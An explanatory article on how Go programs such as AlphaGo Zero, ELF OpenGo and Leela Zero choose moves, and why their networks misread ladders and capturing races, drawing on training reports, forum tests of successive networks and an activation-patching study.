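# Ladders, capturing races and perturbed positions as blind spots of Go value networks

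## Ladders, capturing races and how a Go program chooses a move

Go is a board game for two players, and since 2016 computer programs have played it better than the strongest humans. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

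Other groups rebuilt the design. Facebook built ELF OpenGo, and a community of volunteers computes the network for Leela (*Learning to Play*, 2026). KataGo came later, and Shih, Wu and colleagues still describe it as a state-of-the-art open-source program in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

Programs of this family nevertheless have blind spots, which are types of position that they systematically misjudge even though weaker players, including ordinary amateurs, can judge them correctly. Documented blind spots include ladders (long zigzag chases), long races between two groups to capture each other, and positions with one or two added stones that should make no difference. To follow these cases, the reader needs only a little knowledge of Go but a fairly exact understanding of how the programs choose a move.

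### Liberties, capture and score

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. The empty points directly beside a stone, horizontally or vertically, are its liberties. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group and share their liberties. A player who occupies the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move.

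A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, can never be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, but can fill neither, because the rules forbid placing a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes normally dies, and the players may leave it on the board until the end of the game before removing it.

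The player who controls more of the board wins. In the British Go Association's *How to Play*, a player counts the empty points inside their own territory plus the stones they have captured. The programs instead count every point a player occupies or surrounds. The two methods usually agree on the winner. White also gets points called komi, typically 7.5, as compensation for moving second, and the half point prevents a draw.

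### A ladder, move by move

A ladder is a chase in which each of the attacker's moves puts the fleeing group back in atari. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as "often the first tactic a beginner learns".

Put a white stone on D4 and black stones on C4, D3, E3 and D5. (Letters name the columns from the left, leaving out I, and numbers name the rows from the bottom.) The white stone has one liberty, E4, so it is in atari. White runs there, and the group of two now has two liberties, E5 and F4. Black takes F4. White is in atari again and has to run to E5, which gives the group E6 and F5. Black takes E6, White runs to F5, Black takes G5, White runs to F6, Black takes F7. With X for Black and O for White, the board now looks like this:

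```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . X . .
6  . . . . X O . .
5  . . . X O O X .
4  . . X O O X . .
3  . . . X X . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

White's five stones have a single liberty, G6, and the ladder continues. Black has to choose the correct side every time. If Black had answered the first move at E5 instead of F4, White would have played F4 and had three liberties, ending the ladder.

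On an otherwise empty board, White loses the ladder. It runs to the opposite corner, where White's last move, at T18, leaves the group with one liberty, the corner point T19. Black plays there and captures 30 stones, 58 moves after the starting position (29 by each side). Under the programs' scoring, those 30 points pass from White to Black, a swing of 60 points in a game where komi is 7.5.

If a white stone is added at Q16, twelve columns to the right of D4 and twelve rows up, the first 44 moves stay the same. On the 45th, White plays at Q15, next to the added stone, and has three liberties instead of two. Black can fill only one of them, so White is not in atari and escapes. Black is then worse off than if the chase had never begun, because the chasing stones form a broken diagonal full of weaknesses. A white stone at E7, for example, puts the black stones on E6 and F7 in atari at the same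 time, and Black can save only one. A stone like the one at Q16 is called a ladder breaker. The attacker's stones can matter just as much. In one of the beginner problems on the Go server Pandanet, the chase touches a white stone and still succeeds because a black stone is nearby.

Beginners manage this without reading 58 moves because the pattern repeats. Every four moves the same shape returns, one point further along the diagonal. White's stones fill two neighbouring diagonals, and Black's fill the diagonal on either side. So a player only needs to read the first few moves and check whether anything stands in the way along that strip to the edge of the board. In the forum thread *What's it like reading out a ladder?*, macelee (2016), a 5-dan amateur, gives the rule that if you picture the two diagonal lines, the ladder fails when the possible breaker lies between them or just touches them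 from outside.

Reading a ladder takes a person some effort. In *Practicing reading ladders*, philosophyandgo complained of losing the line in the open spaces of the board, and the first advice in reply was to check the result against the diagonal. The difficulty is in following the line by eye, though, and a ladder of 58 moves takes no more thought than one of 20. A program that works forward one position at a time, however, has no such shortcut unless its network has learned one, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late.

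### Counting a capturing race

In a capturing race (*semeai* in Japanese), two adjacent enemy groups have no room for two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. Players work out who wins a simple race by arithmetic, using techniques that are centuries old, according to Müller's *Race to Capture*.

Suppose each group has four liberties, none shared, and Black moves first. Black fills White's liberties on moves 1, 3, 5 and 7, and move 7 captures. White has had only moves 2, 4 and 6, so Black's group still has one liberty. If White had moved first, White would have won in the same way. *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021) begins with this race.

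If White's group has a fifth liberty, Black loses even when moving first. Black needs moves 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to capture, while White needs only moves 2, 4, 6 and 8. In general, if the player to move has *m* liberties and the opponent has *n*, the player to move would capture on move 2*n* − 1 and the opponent on move 2*m*. The player to move therefore wins when *n* is at most *m*, and loses otherwise.

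The size of the groups doesn't change the calculation. If each side has twenty liberties, the player to move wins on move 39. If the player to move has twenty and the opponent has twenty-one, the player to move loses on move 40. A difference of one liberty decides a capture about forty moves away, but a human can tell the result just by counting liberties.

Shared liberties complicate the count, since a player who fills one also removes a liberty from their own group. In antti's example, the groups share three liberties, Black has two more of their own and White has four more. If White moves first, White captures Black's group. If Black moves first, the race ends in seki, a standoff in which two shared liberties remain, neither side can fill one without being captured, and both groups stay on the board. An eye also changes the count, because the shared liberties then count only for the group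 with the eye. Real races often combine these complications with stones that are short of liberties, and then players have to read out the moves rather than rely on counting.

### One network, two outputs

AlphaGo Zero and its relatives have two working parts, a neural network and a tree search.

The network takes in the board position and the last few moves. For every legal move it returns a probability, called the move's prior, which reflects how promising the move looks before any reading ahead. It also returns a single estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. The first AlphaGo used a policy network for the priors and a separate value network for the estimate. AlphaGo Zero merged them into one network, but its two halves are still called the policy and value networks.

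A blind spot harms the program's play through the value network. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, every judgment based on that position contains the same error until the search reaches a position where the group is clearly lost.

### The search

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass starts at the root, follows moves already in the tree until it steps to a position not yet there, and adds that one position. The network evaluates it, and the value goes into the running average of every move on the path that led there. One such pass is a playout. Other authors write simulation, visit or rollout for the same unit, and "playout" stands for all of them in what follows. (Silver and colleagues keep "rollout" for an older technique, in which the program played a quick game to the end to see who won. AlphaGo Zero does without it.)

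At each step down the tree the program has to decide which move to follow. The rule is called PUCT, and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, prints it in this form:

PUCT(c) = V(c) + c_PUCT · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

Here c is a candidate move, V(c) is the average value of all the positions the search has examined after that move, and P(c) is the move's prior. N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, and ΣN is the total over all candidate moves in the same position. The constant c_PUCT sets the weight of the second term; in Wu's paper it is 1.1. The program follows the move with the highest sum of the two terms. V(c) favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second term favours moves that have a high prior from the network but few playouts.

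Take a position with two serious candidates after 100 playouts, and count a certain win as 1 and a certain loss as −1. Move A has a prior of 0.50, an average value of 0.20 and 90 playouts. Move B has a prior of 0.20, an average value of 0.10 and 10 playouts. The square root of 100 is 10, so:

- A scores 0.20 + 1.1 × 0.50 × 10 / 91 = 0.260
- B scores 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.20 × 10 / 11 = 0.300

The next playout goes to B, although A has the better average. If B's average stays at 0.10, B also gets the two playouts after that. By then its bonus has shrunk enough for A to lead, 0.261 to 0.259, and the search returns to A.

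A move with no playouts has no average value, so the program must estimate one. KataGo takes the average value of the current position and subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the summed priors of the moves already tried. In the example, that gives about 0.19 − 0.17 = 0.02. A third move with a prior of 0.001 would get a bonus of only 0.01, for a total of about 0.03, compared with 0.26 for A. A winning move that the policy network rates close to zero can therefore go a long time without a playout.

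In match play, AlphaGo Zero finishes its search and chooses the move that received the most playouts. Search makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone, always playing the move with the highest prior, at 3,055 Elo, and the same network with search at 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

### Training by self-play

The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself, in which a search chooses every move. From each position, the policy network learns to match the search's distribution of playouts over the moves, which is usually a better guide than the priors the search started from, and the value network learns to predict who won the game. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce stronger games to train on. In its first run AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million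 games in about three days, with 1,600 playouts per move. To make the program try moves it would otherwise pass over, the designers mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter.

A game of 200 moves gives the policy network up to 200 detailed distributions to learn from, but it gives the value network only one result, a win or a loss, attached to every position. Wu calls the value target "highly data-limited". He therefore had KataGo play most moves quickly, with 100 playouts at first and 200 later, and run a full search of 600 playouts, later 1,000, on only a quarter of the turns. This produced more games, and so more results, for the same computing time.

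The result of a game also doesn't show which judgment was wrong. If the program loses because it misread one corner, the value network learns that the whole position was worse than it had estimated, and needs many games to learn that the corner was the cause. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board, so that a misjudged group produces an error at that group's location. In Wu's test runs, a version without these two targets needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. However, the scores and owners still come from the program's own games, so the network gets almost no correction on formations that hardly ever arise in self-play.

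## How AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo learned ladders

### What DeepMind reported

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. In their paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that the program, which learned without human games, "rapidly progressed" from random moves to a sophisticated understanding of openings, life and death, capturing races, endgames and several other concepts. But it understood ladders only "much later in training", which they found surprising.

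The remark concerns the three-day run of 4.9 million games, which used a 20-block network. DeepMind tracked some other kinds of knowledge closely in that run. It published a timeline showing the hour when each of five common corner sequences first appeared, and printed games from hours 3, 19 and 70. At hour 3 the program greedily captured stones like a beginner, and by hour 19 it had learned the fundamentals of life and death. For ladders, DeepMind gave no date, test positions or count of mistakes, and did not explain the delay. It was just as brief about capturing races, and did not say how long a race the program could judge.

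David Silver, the paper's first author, wrote on Reddit that month that early in training the program occasionally played ladders out across the whole board, even when its understanding of the rest of the game was already quite sophisticated. He said that in the games his team had analysed, the fully trained program read "all meaningful ladders correctly". It had no special input for ladders, whereas the first AlphaGo received the results of a ladder search along with the position.

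It's unclear how strong this evidence is. Silver did not say how many games the team had analysed, or what made a ladder meaningful. He may have used "fully trained" to mean the larger AlphaGo Zero, which had 40 blocks and learned from 29 million games over 40 days. A program that avoids ladders it can't read would also look good by this measure, because a game contains only the ladders that the two players allow.

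### A test made from 100 games

The first published measurement came from Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which rebuilt AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and tested the network's ladder play throughout training. Like AlphaGo Zero in its three-day run, the network had 20 blocks and played itself with 1,600 playouts per move. It trained for longer, with 2,000 graphics processors producing about 20 million games over 16 days, roughly four times as many as AlphaGo Zero had played.

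To get test positions, the team had an early version of the program, the prototype, play on the Computer Go Server, where Go programs play each other online. They collected 100 games that contained a ladder, extracted the decisive position from each, and rotated and reflected it to get eight versions, or 800 positions in all. The correct move rotates or reflects with the stones, so the extra versions check whether the network's evaluation depends on the direction of the ladder. The 800 positions still come from only 100 ladder situations.

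The team then recorded how often the program chose a mistaken move in these positions as training went on. In their printed example, the program played Black and went into a ladder that it wrongly rated as favourable.

Tian and colleagues trained the network on 1.5 million minibatches. Each minibatch is a sample of 2,048 positions, after which the training program adjusts the network's weights once. The learning rate sets the size of that adjustment. They cut it to a tenth of its previous value twice, after 500,000 and 1 million minibatches.

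While the learning rate stayed fixed, ELF OpenGo generally made fewer ladder mistakes as training continued. After a cut in the learning rate, it made more mistakes and then recovered. Its mistake rate also fluctuated considerably between cuts, and it was still making mistakes late in training. Tian and colleagues did not explain the setbacks. DeepMind also cut AlphaGo Zero's learning rate tenfold, after 400,000 minibatches and again after 600,000, so its ladder play may have worsened temporarily in the same way, but DeepMind published nothing that would show whether it did.

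The setbacks are odd because the network's general playing strength rose over the same period. It drew level with the prototype after roughly 1 million minibatches and won 60% of games against it at the end. A rating based on wins would therefore not have shown the ladder problem.

When the team raised the number of playouts from 1,600 to 6,400 per move, the program's ladder play improved. They also found that each doubling of playouts adds about 200 Elo points, so this increase was worth about 400 points, which corresponds to winning ten games in eleven against the 1,600-playout version. Despite that gain in overall strength, the program still misplayed some ladders that a beginner could solve by looking along the diagonal.

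In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, the forum user Uberdude (2019), a 4-dan amateur, described the same dependence on playouts in a single position. He loaded two ELF networks into Leela Zero's search and gave them a position from a professional game in which the ladder worked, so running was hopeless. The older network chose to run. The retrained one briefly preferred running but declined after a few thousand playouts, and he warned that it might still run at around 1,600.

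The team chose the 100 positions because a ladder decided each one, and they describe the set as difficult. It can be used to compare one network over time and at different search lengths, but it does not measure how often ELF misread a ladder in ordinary games.

### Unbeaten against professionals

By then, the prototype had won all 20 of its 2018 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Kim Ji-seok, ranked third, and Shin Jin-seo, ranked fifth. Each professional played five games with no time limit, while the program took up to 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 playouts.

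The first two of 14 games from April 2018 used a weaker network and about 20,000 playouts per move rather than 80,000, according to notes published by PyTorch, the software project that hosts ELF's code.

Tian and colleagues plotted the program's estimate of its chances, move by move, for eight of the 20 games. The estimate sometimes falls suddenly, which means that the search had rated the position as good until the opponent's reply, or a few more moves, revealed something it had missed. Tian and colleagues took these falls as signs of "various weaknesses (e.g. ladder exploitation)". The professionals could not keep the advantage they gained this way.

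The paper does not identify which of the falls came from a ladder, so the games are weaker evidence about ladders than the 100 test positions. The games still suggest that 50 times the playouts of self-play did not remove surprises. They also used a different network, about 150 Elo points weaker than the one whose ladder play the team tracked.

In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides about the project, Yuandong Tian asked "Did we solve ladder?" and answered "No". He explained that the program is strong anyway because it plays other moves and avoids these situations. He also reported that it beat Taiwanese professionals 27–0 at about 2,000 playouts per move, close to the 1,600 used in the ladder test. To exploit the weakness, a professional would have had to get a decisive ladder onto the board and then win the rest of the game against a much stronger player.

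Other programs soon overtook ELF. When Wu tested KataGo, the last Leela Zero networks were well ahead of ELF, and KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF at 9 seconds per move. The ladder measurements therefore describe one network of 2018 and 2019, but they remain useful because it was trained in almost the same way as AlphaGo Zero, whose training nobody outside DeepMind could examine.

### Why ladders come late

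Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise specific situations instead. An inductive bias is any part of a learning system's design that affects how it generalises from examples. In these networks, each convolutional layer computes a value for every point on the board from the three-by-three area around that point in the previous layer, using the same calculation everywhere. This suits most of Go well, because stones mainly affect their neighbours and a shape that is good in one corner is usually good in another.

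Ladders are hard for this design. In the example that starts at D4, the result depends on whether White has a stone at Q16, but the board near D4 looks the same either way. Information about that stone has to pass through many layers before it can affect the network's evaluation of D4, so the network's depth limits which ladders it can read without search.

Ladders would be hard to memorise case by case. The chase from D4 fills 58 points, and a stone already on one of them can change the outcome. The same chase can start from other points and head for any of the four corners. A person handles all these cases with one rule about diagonals. A network without that rule would need examples from much of the range, and it would do badly on ladders unlike those in its training data.

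In announcing the retrained program, Facebook AI Research (2019) similarly said that the program probably learns ladders by "brute force", so each extra length of ladder takes extra training. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* (2017) went further, reporting that novices extrapolate a repeating pattern while AlphaGo Zero is "not capable of extrapolation". That can't be quite right, since these programs play well in positions that no one has seen before. More plausibly, they extrapolate poorly along the length of a ladder.

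The best support for it comes from a different part of Tian and colleagues' paper. They expected the network to learn good endgame moves first and earlier moves later, because the only reward comes at the end of the game. To check, they compared its moves with those of the prototype and of professionals at three stages of the game. The opening lagged, partly because of a problem early in the run, but moves 61 to 120 improved at nearly the same rate as moves 121 to 180. So in ordinary positions the network evidently didn't have to learn backwards from the end step by step. Tian and colleagues think its inductive bias let it get the easy situations right quickly.

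The network does seem to have learned ladders backwards, starting from the capture. Tian's slides list three situations: the program runs out a ladder and loses, it runs out a shorter ladder and loses, and it doesn't run. He adds that "value propagation is really slow" because only one long path is correct. The steps are probably as follows. At first the value network rates the fleeing group as safe, so the program runs until the group dies at the edge of the board. After enough such games, the network recognises positions a few moves before the capture as lost. A search that starts a little earlier then reaches those positions, so the program stops running sooner and the network learns to recognise earlier positions as lost too. If each round of learning extended this back by ten moves, a ladder of 58 moves would need six rounds.

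The fluctuation in ladder skill also looks more like memorised cases than a rule, because a network that had learned the diagonal rule wouldn't lose it when the learning rate fell. This evidence is weaker, since ELF's overall results against fixed opponents also swung widely, and those swings didn't shrink when the learning rate fell. Sorting the mistakes by ladder length would test the idea more directly, by showing whether the network misreads long ladders more often, but Tian and colleagues did not report this.

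Facebook AI Research gave a second reason: even if the search is likely to find the right move at each step, it is unlikely to find all the right moves in a long sequence. A search that picked correctly 90% of the time would follow a 20-move ladder to the end about 12% of the time, and a 58-move ladder about 0.2% of the time. At 95% per move, it would finish the 58-move ladder about 5% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because PUCT does not choose at random, but longer ladders are still harder to follow to the end. This fits the finding that four times as many playouts reduced the mistakes without removing them.

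Another explanation is that a network can't learn ladders in small steps. It can learn life and death from tiny groups whose fate is clear within a few moves, then move up to larger ones, and what it learns at each stage already helps it win games. But if it reads the first 40 moves of a ladder correctly and misses the stone that matters on move 45, its answer is as wrong as if it had read nothing, so training has no partial success to build on until the whole chain of layers works.

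The argument doesn't hold in that strong form, because ladders come in all lengths and a network can learn them in stages. A ladder that starts near the edge of the board is over in a few moves, and the last ten moves of a long ladder look much like a short one. Tian's three situations suggest that ELF did advance through such stages. But there are many of them, and a network gains little from learning one until a ladder of about that length decides a game. This makes the argument a more modest version of Facebook AI Research's point about length.

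Ladders may also have mattered less in self-play than human players would expect. Both sides in a self-play game use the same network, so a player who can't read ladders faces an opponent with the same weakness. Which side gains from a ladder is then close to luck, and reading it correctly seems to bring little advantage. Silver and colleagues did not suggest this. ELF's record gives the idea some support, since ELF beat professionals 20 times out of 20 despite a known ladder weakness.

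That record shows that the weakness did the network little harm, but it doesn't explain why the network was slow to lose it. A misread ladder across the whole board can decide nearly any game. The result may look like luck to the players, but it depends on whether there is a ladder breaker, and the training data records who won. A network that connected the ladder breaker to the result would beat its predecessor in every game where a ladder came up. The signal is there whenever the players run a ladder out, but the network's design makes it hard to link that signal to one distant stone.

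Self-play could still slow the learning by supplying too few ladders. If the program comes to avoid ladders, as Tian reports, fewer of them appear in its training games. ELF trained on only its latest 500,000 games and produced about 13 games per minibatch, so each game dropped out of the training data after roughly 38,000 of the run's 1.5 million minibatches. As ladders became rarer in the data, the network might forget how to handle them and start misplaying them again. That would explain some of the fluctuation, but it is a guess. Facebook AI Research released all 20 million self-play games and the 1,500 intermediate networks, so a researcher could check this by counting the ladders at each stage of training.

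## How Leela Zero reads ladders

Leela Zero was a public attempt to repeat AlphaGo Zero. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started it in 2017 and followed DeepMind's published design almost exactly, so the network received no information about ladders. He did not have DeepMind's hardware, so volunteers ran a program at home that generated self-play games and sent them to a server. Their computers also played matches between each newly trained network and the current one. If the new network won clearly, it replaced the current one and was given a number.

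Leela Zero's network had 5 blocks at the start of 2018. It grew in steps, and by network 258, early in 2020, it had 40, as many as the largest AlphaGo Zero network. The project stopped in 2021. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero's networks, but anyone could download Leela Zero's, including old ones, so one user was able to test seven generations of the program on the same ladder.

### Breakers that broke nothing

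The 5-block network already played at a strong amateur level. In January 2018, in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a user called Aram reported that an earlier version had reached 4 dan on the Fox server after more than 200 games against people. Aram also linked to a match game between two networks in which one side seemed to play a ladder breaker against a long ladder from move 51 on. Vesa, a 5-dan amateur, answered that the stone touched the ladder's path but the ladder still worked.

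Uberdude concluded that the networks had learned what a ladder breaker looks like, a stone attached in the diagonal path, without reading out whether it works. Another user, moha, pointed out that the ladder was only about eight points long. That was just inside the network's range, and the consequences of the supposed breaker probably lay outside it. A few days later Uberdude posted a game in which Leela Zero got into ladder trouble against a human.

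That summer MKyle (2018), in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, asked whether such a program would treat a ladder as a coin toss, avoiding it when ahead and seeking it when behind. moha replied that early Leela Zero had been prone to something like this, and that the match system had made it worse. The server stopped a match early if the first results were lopsided, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones, and a ladder in the opening can decide a game quickly. According to moha, the program's tendency to play ladders also swung back and forth for a time, probably depending on whether more ladders had succeeded or failed in a network's training games. moha followed the project and the account is plausible, but nobody in the thread tested it.

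Larger networks helped but did not fully solve the problem. A user in the *Leela Zero progress thread* on another Go forum wrote that ladders sometimes "still ruin the day even for the 40b networks".

### How far the network can see

Each three-by-three convolution carries information one point in any direction, diagonals included. Leela Zero has one convolution at the input and two in each block. With *b* blocks, information can therefore travel 2*b* + 1 points.

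A 5-block network reaches 11 points. In the ladder that starts at D4, the breaker at Q16 is 12 diagonal steps away, one point beyond that reach. A 6-block network reaches 13 points, which is just enough. Crossing the whole board takes 18 steps, which requires 9 blocks. A 20-block network reaches 41 points and a 40-block network 81, more than four times the width of the board.

Pascutto objected that the limit isn't this strict, because information from the two corners can meet in the middle. D4 and Q16 are each six steps from the centre point, K10, so three blocks are enough to bring both there. The last layers then connect every point to every output, so what the network computes at K10 can still affect the prior of a move near D4. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo and posts as lightvector, doubted that these last layers do much for ladders, because the part that produces the priors keeps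 only two numbers per point. He called a reach of 13 "theoretically *barely* enough" for some ladders across the board and expected a network to learn them much more easily with more layers than the minimum.

The network needs enough reach, but its layers also have to process the information along the way. According to moha, the network would have to find the nearest stone along each of two adjacent diagonals and compare their colours and distances. This takes several layers in combination.

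Wu tested this with networks trained on professional games. When he trained a network to mark every stone that could not escape from atari, instead of predicting the professional's next move, it learned to solve ladders nearly as long as its convolutions could span. The network received liberty counts as inputs, which made the task easier. Still, the result is evidence against Tian and colleagues' suspicion that convolutional networks are unsuited to ladders. They can learn the rule if the training target requires it, but predicting moves and results requires it only occasionally.

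A later experiment shows that a network may learn little about ladders without that kind of target. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 10-block convolutional network, with a reach of 21, on a million games between strong players on the Tygem server. They then froze it and trained only a small extra output to predict whether the fleeing stones in a ladder escape, which can succeed only if the frozen network already computes something useful. The output was right on 59.15% of 166,500 test ladders, in a collection where half the ladders work.

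A network in which three of the ten blocks were Transformer blocks scored 80.01% on the same test. A Transformer block lets every point use information from every other point in one step. Ju and colleagues counted an undecided answer as wrong, so the other network's 59% is not directly comparable with the 50% of a coin toss, and neither network had learned from self-play. But both could draw on the whole board, and the one with Transformer blocks scored much higher on ladders.

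### One ladder, seven networks

The most detailed test of Leela Zero itself came from a 3-dan amateur, xela (2020), in *How LZ reads out ladders*. It uses a corner from a complicated opening sequence in which both players have gone wrong. X is Black and O is White:

```
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . X O O b . .
4  . . X X O X a .
3  . . . O X O . .
2  . . . X X O . .
1  . . . . . . . .
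   A B C D E F G H
```

White can put the black stone on F4 in atari by playing at a (G4). If Black runs to b (F5), a ladder begins and heads for the upper right. On one board, White has the stones in that corner and the ladder works, so White should play G4 and Black should then play elsewhere. On the other board, Black has stones at Q16 and R17, so the ladder fails and G4 is a mistake. If White plays it anyway, Black has to run.

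The test covered both boards from both sides, with 2,000 playouts for each network in each position. This is what the networks did with White to move:

| Network | Blocks | Reach | Prior of G4, ladder works | Prior of G4, ladder fails | Playouts on G4, ladder fails | Choice, ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 11 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
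| 116 | 10 | 21 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 41 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

In the networks with up to 20 blocks, the prior of G4 was almost the same whether or not the ladder worked. They rated starting the ladder as a good move in general, and the stones in the far corner changed the prior by at most five percentage points, even though the 20-block network had more than twice the reach it needed. Only the 40-block network's prior changed substantially, from 97% to 3%. The two boards also differ in their other corners, so the ladder may not account for the whole change, but a change this large for a single move in the lower left is hard to explain otherwise.

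The small networks still avoided the mistake because they read the ladder out. Network 57 needed a little over 500 playouts to find that C3 was better than G4. Networks 116, 157 and 173 got it wrong, though they were much stronger players.

After G4, network 116 gave Black's escape at F5 a prior of only 6%, compared with 40% and 31% for invasions of two other corners. F5 got 34 playouts, which followed the chase for 20 moves, to the centre of the board, where the value network rated the position at 79% for White. Twenty-one moves later, Black would have connected to the stone on Q16, but the line already looked lost for Black, so the search went back to the invasions and G4 kept its good rating. According to xela, the policy was sharp enough to drop unpromising moves quickly but not good enough to detect the ladder breaker.

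It's less obvious why the networks erred towards treating ladders as working. Another user, kwhyte, had predicted this tendency in January 2018, during the exchange between Uberdude, moha and Spight in *Leela Zero Stuck*. Running out a ladder that works loses the whole group, while chasing a ladder that fails usually loses less, so a network that can't tell them apart does best at first to treat ladders as working. Uberdude remembered the same tendency from the time of network 157, and the opposite in ELF, which tended to treat ladders as failing.

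### At a glance or move by move

With Black to move on the board where the ladder works, the correct decision is not to run. The larger networks generally read less before deciding, though the amount did not fall at every step:

| Network | Prior of running at F5 | Playouts on F5 | How it judged the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 1,977 | wrongly, and ran |
| 57 | 31% | 66 | read it to the end |
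| 91 | 59% | 189 | read it to the end |
| 116 | 19% | 64 | read it to the end |
| 157 | 1% | 14 | read a few steps |
| 173 | 5% | 29 | read a few steps |
| 258 | too low to register | 0 | did not read it |

A chase across the board takes about 60 moves, so at one position per playout a search needs at least 60 playouts to read it to the end, and more if it tries other moves along the way. Networks 157 and 173 needed fewer because their value networks evaluated the position as lost for Black after a few moves of the chase, and network 258 needed no reading.

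The value networks of the small versions gave the search little help. Network 91 rated one position almost at the end of the ladder at 69% for Black, and its rating changed to 100% for White after White's next move.

Network 45 failed differently. On the board where the ladder works, its first choice was the right move, G4, and on its 236th playout the search followed the chase most of the way to the far corner. The value network gave White a 47% chance of winning there, although White was about to capture everything. The search never returned to that line and chose C3. When xela let it run for a million playouts, it spent 967,909 on C3 and 13,831 on G4, and still rated C3 higher, with a win rate of 37.5% against 35.4%. This network had trained on 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge dan-level amateurs.

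It is unclear whether network 258 really judges ladders at a glance. Uberdude suspected that it might only have learned a rule of thumb, that a ladder towards the upper right is good for Black when Black has a stone in that corner. He suggested moving the stone to the left one point at a time to see whether the rating changed exactly where the stone stops breaking the ladder. xela liked the idea but did not post a result.

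### The ladder that comes later

Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur, came close to running that test. He took the board where the ladder works, let White start it with G4, and had Black answer far away at P15, on the ladder's path. The ladder now fails, so White should deal with the ladder, for example by capturing at F5. The top move of network 266, a successor of 258, switched between F5 and Q14, a local answer to P15 that does nothing about the ladder. By 100,000 playouts, it had settled on Q14.

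Sigaty ran Leela Zero for 1.3 million playouts, and only three of them tried Black's escape at F5. When he played that move himself, the search worked out the ladder within 2,000 playouts and its estimate of White's winning chances fell. KataGo, which receives ladder results as an input, handled the same position in 252 playouts.

So the network's policy, before any search, was wrong just after a new ladder breaker had appeared. It had learned that Black doesn't run from this atari, and one new stone eleven rows up did not change the prior enough. Search would have corrected this, as it did once F5 was on the board, but the prior guides the search, so F5 got hardly any playouts.

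The difficulty grows with every move between the current position and the ladder. Suppose a search has 1,600 playouts, and each move gets half the playouts of the position before it. A position four moves ahead then gets 100. Network 116 gave Black's escape 34 of the 1,852 playouts that went through G4 (just under 2%). At that rate the escape would get about two playouts out of 100, for a ladder that takes dozens of moves to resolve. If the same ladder were in the current position, that position would get all 1,600 playouts. In MKyle's thread, moha had already noted that a network that considers every ladder and relies on the search to resolve it will correctly handle only ladders at or near the current position.

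This also explains why users could disagree about whether larger networks had solved the problem. A program can pass every test that starts with a ladder on the board and still choose a sequence that is bad because a ladder near its end doesn't work.

### Inside the network

The priors show that the 40-block network takes the far corner into account, but not how. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for Go concepts inside ELF OpenGo. They wrote rules that mark whether a ladder, cut, eye or wall is present, and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recover these marks from the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes on. The probes worked best on the early layers, with an average score of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe shows only that the information is available. The network may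 not use it, and knowing that a ladder is present is not enough to know who wins it.

In 2023, researchers studied how Leela Zero's 40-block network reads ladders without search. They built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder with the attacker to move, but only one had a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the chase an average prior of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. The researchers then ran the network on the board without the breaker, replaced some of its activations with those from the other board, and measured how much of the drop in the prior this produced. This method, called activation patching, shows which parts of the network cause the change in its output.

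Each layer in this network has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for each of the 361 points. Overwriting a single channel in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect, and the next most important channel produced 15.7%. So a stone far from the ladder changes the network's choice of move mainly through one early channel.

That channel does not detect ladders. When the researchers moved one of the attacking stones so that there was no ladder, the priors changed completely but the channel hardly changed. Other parts of the network evidently recognise the ladder and combine that information with the channel's signal, which probably indicates whether a stone lies in a certain diagonal direction.

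The signal also appears about as early as possible. On one of the boards, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the channel differed sharply between the two boards by the fifth block. That leaves the network almost no room to play out the chase. Its method looks much more like a beginner's shortcut of checking the strip along the diagonal.

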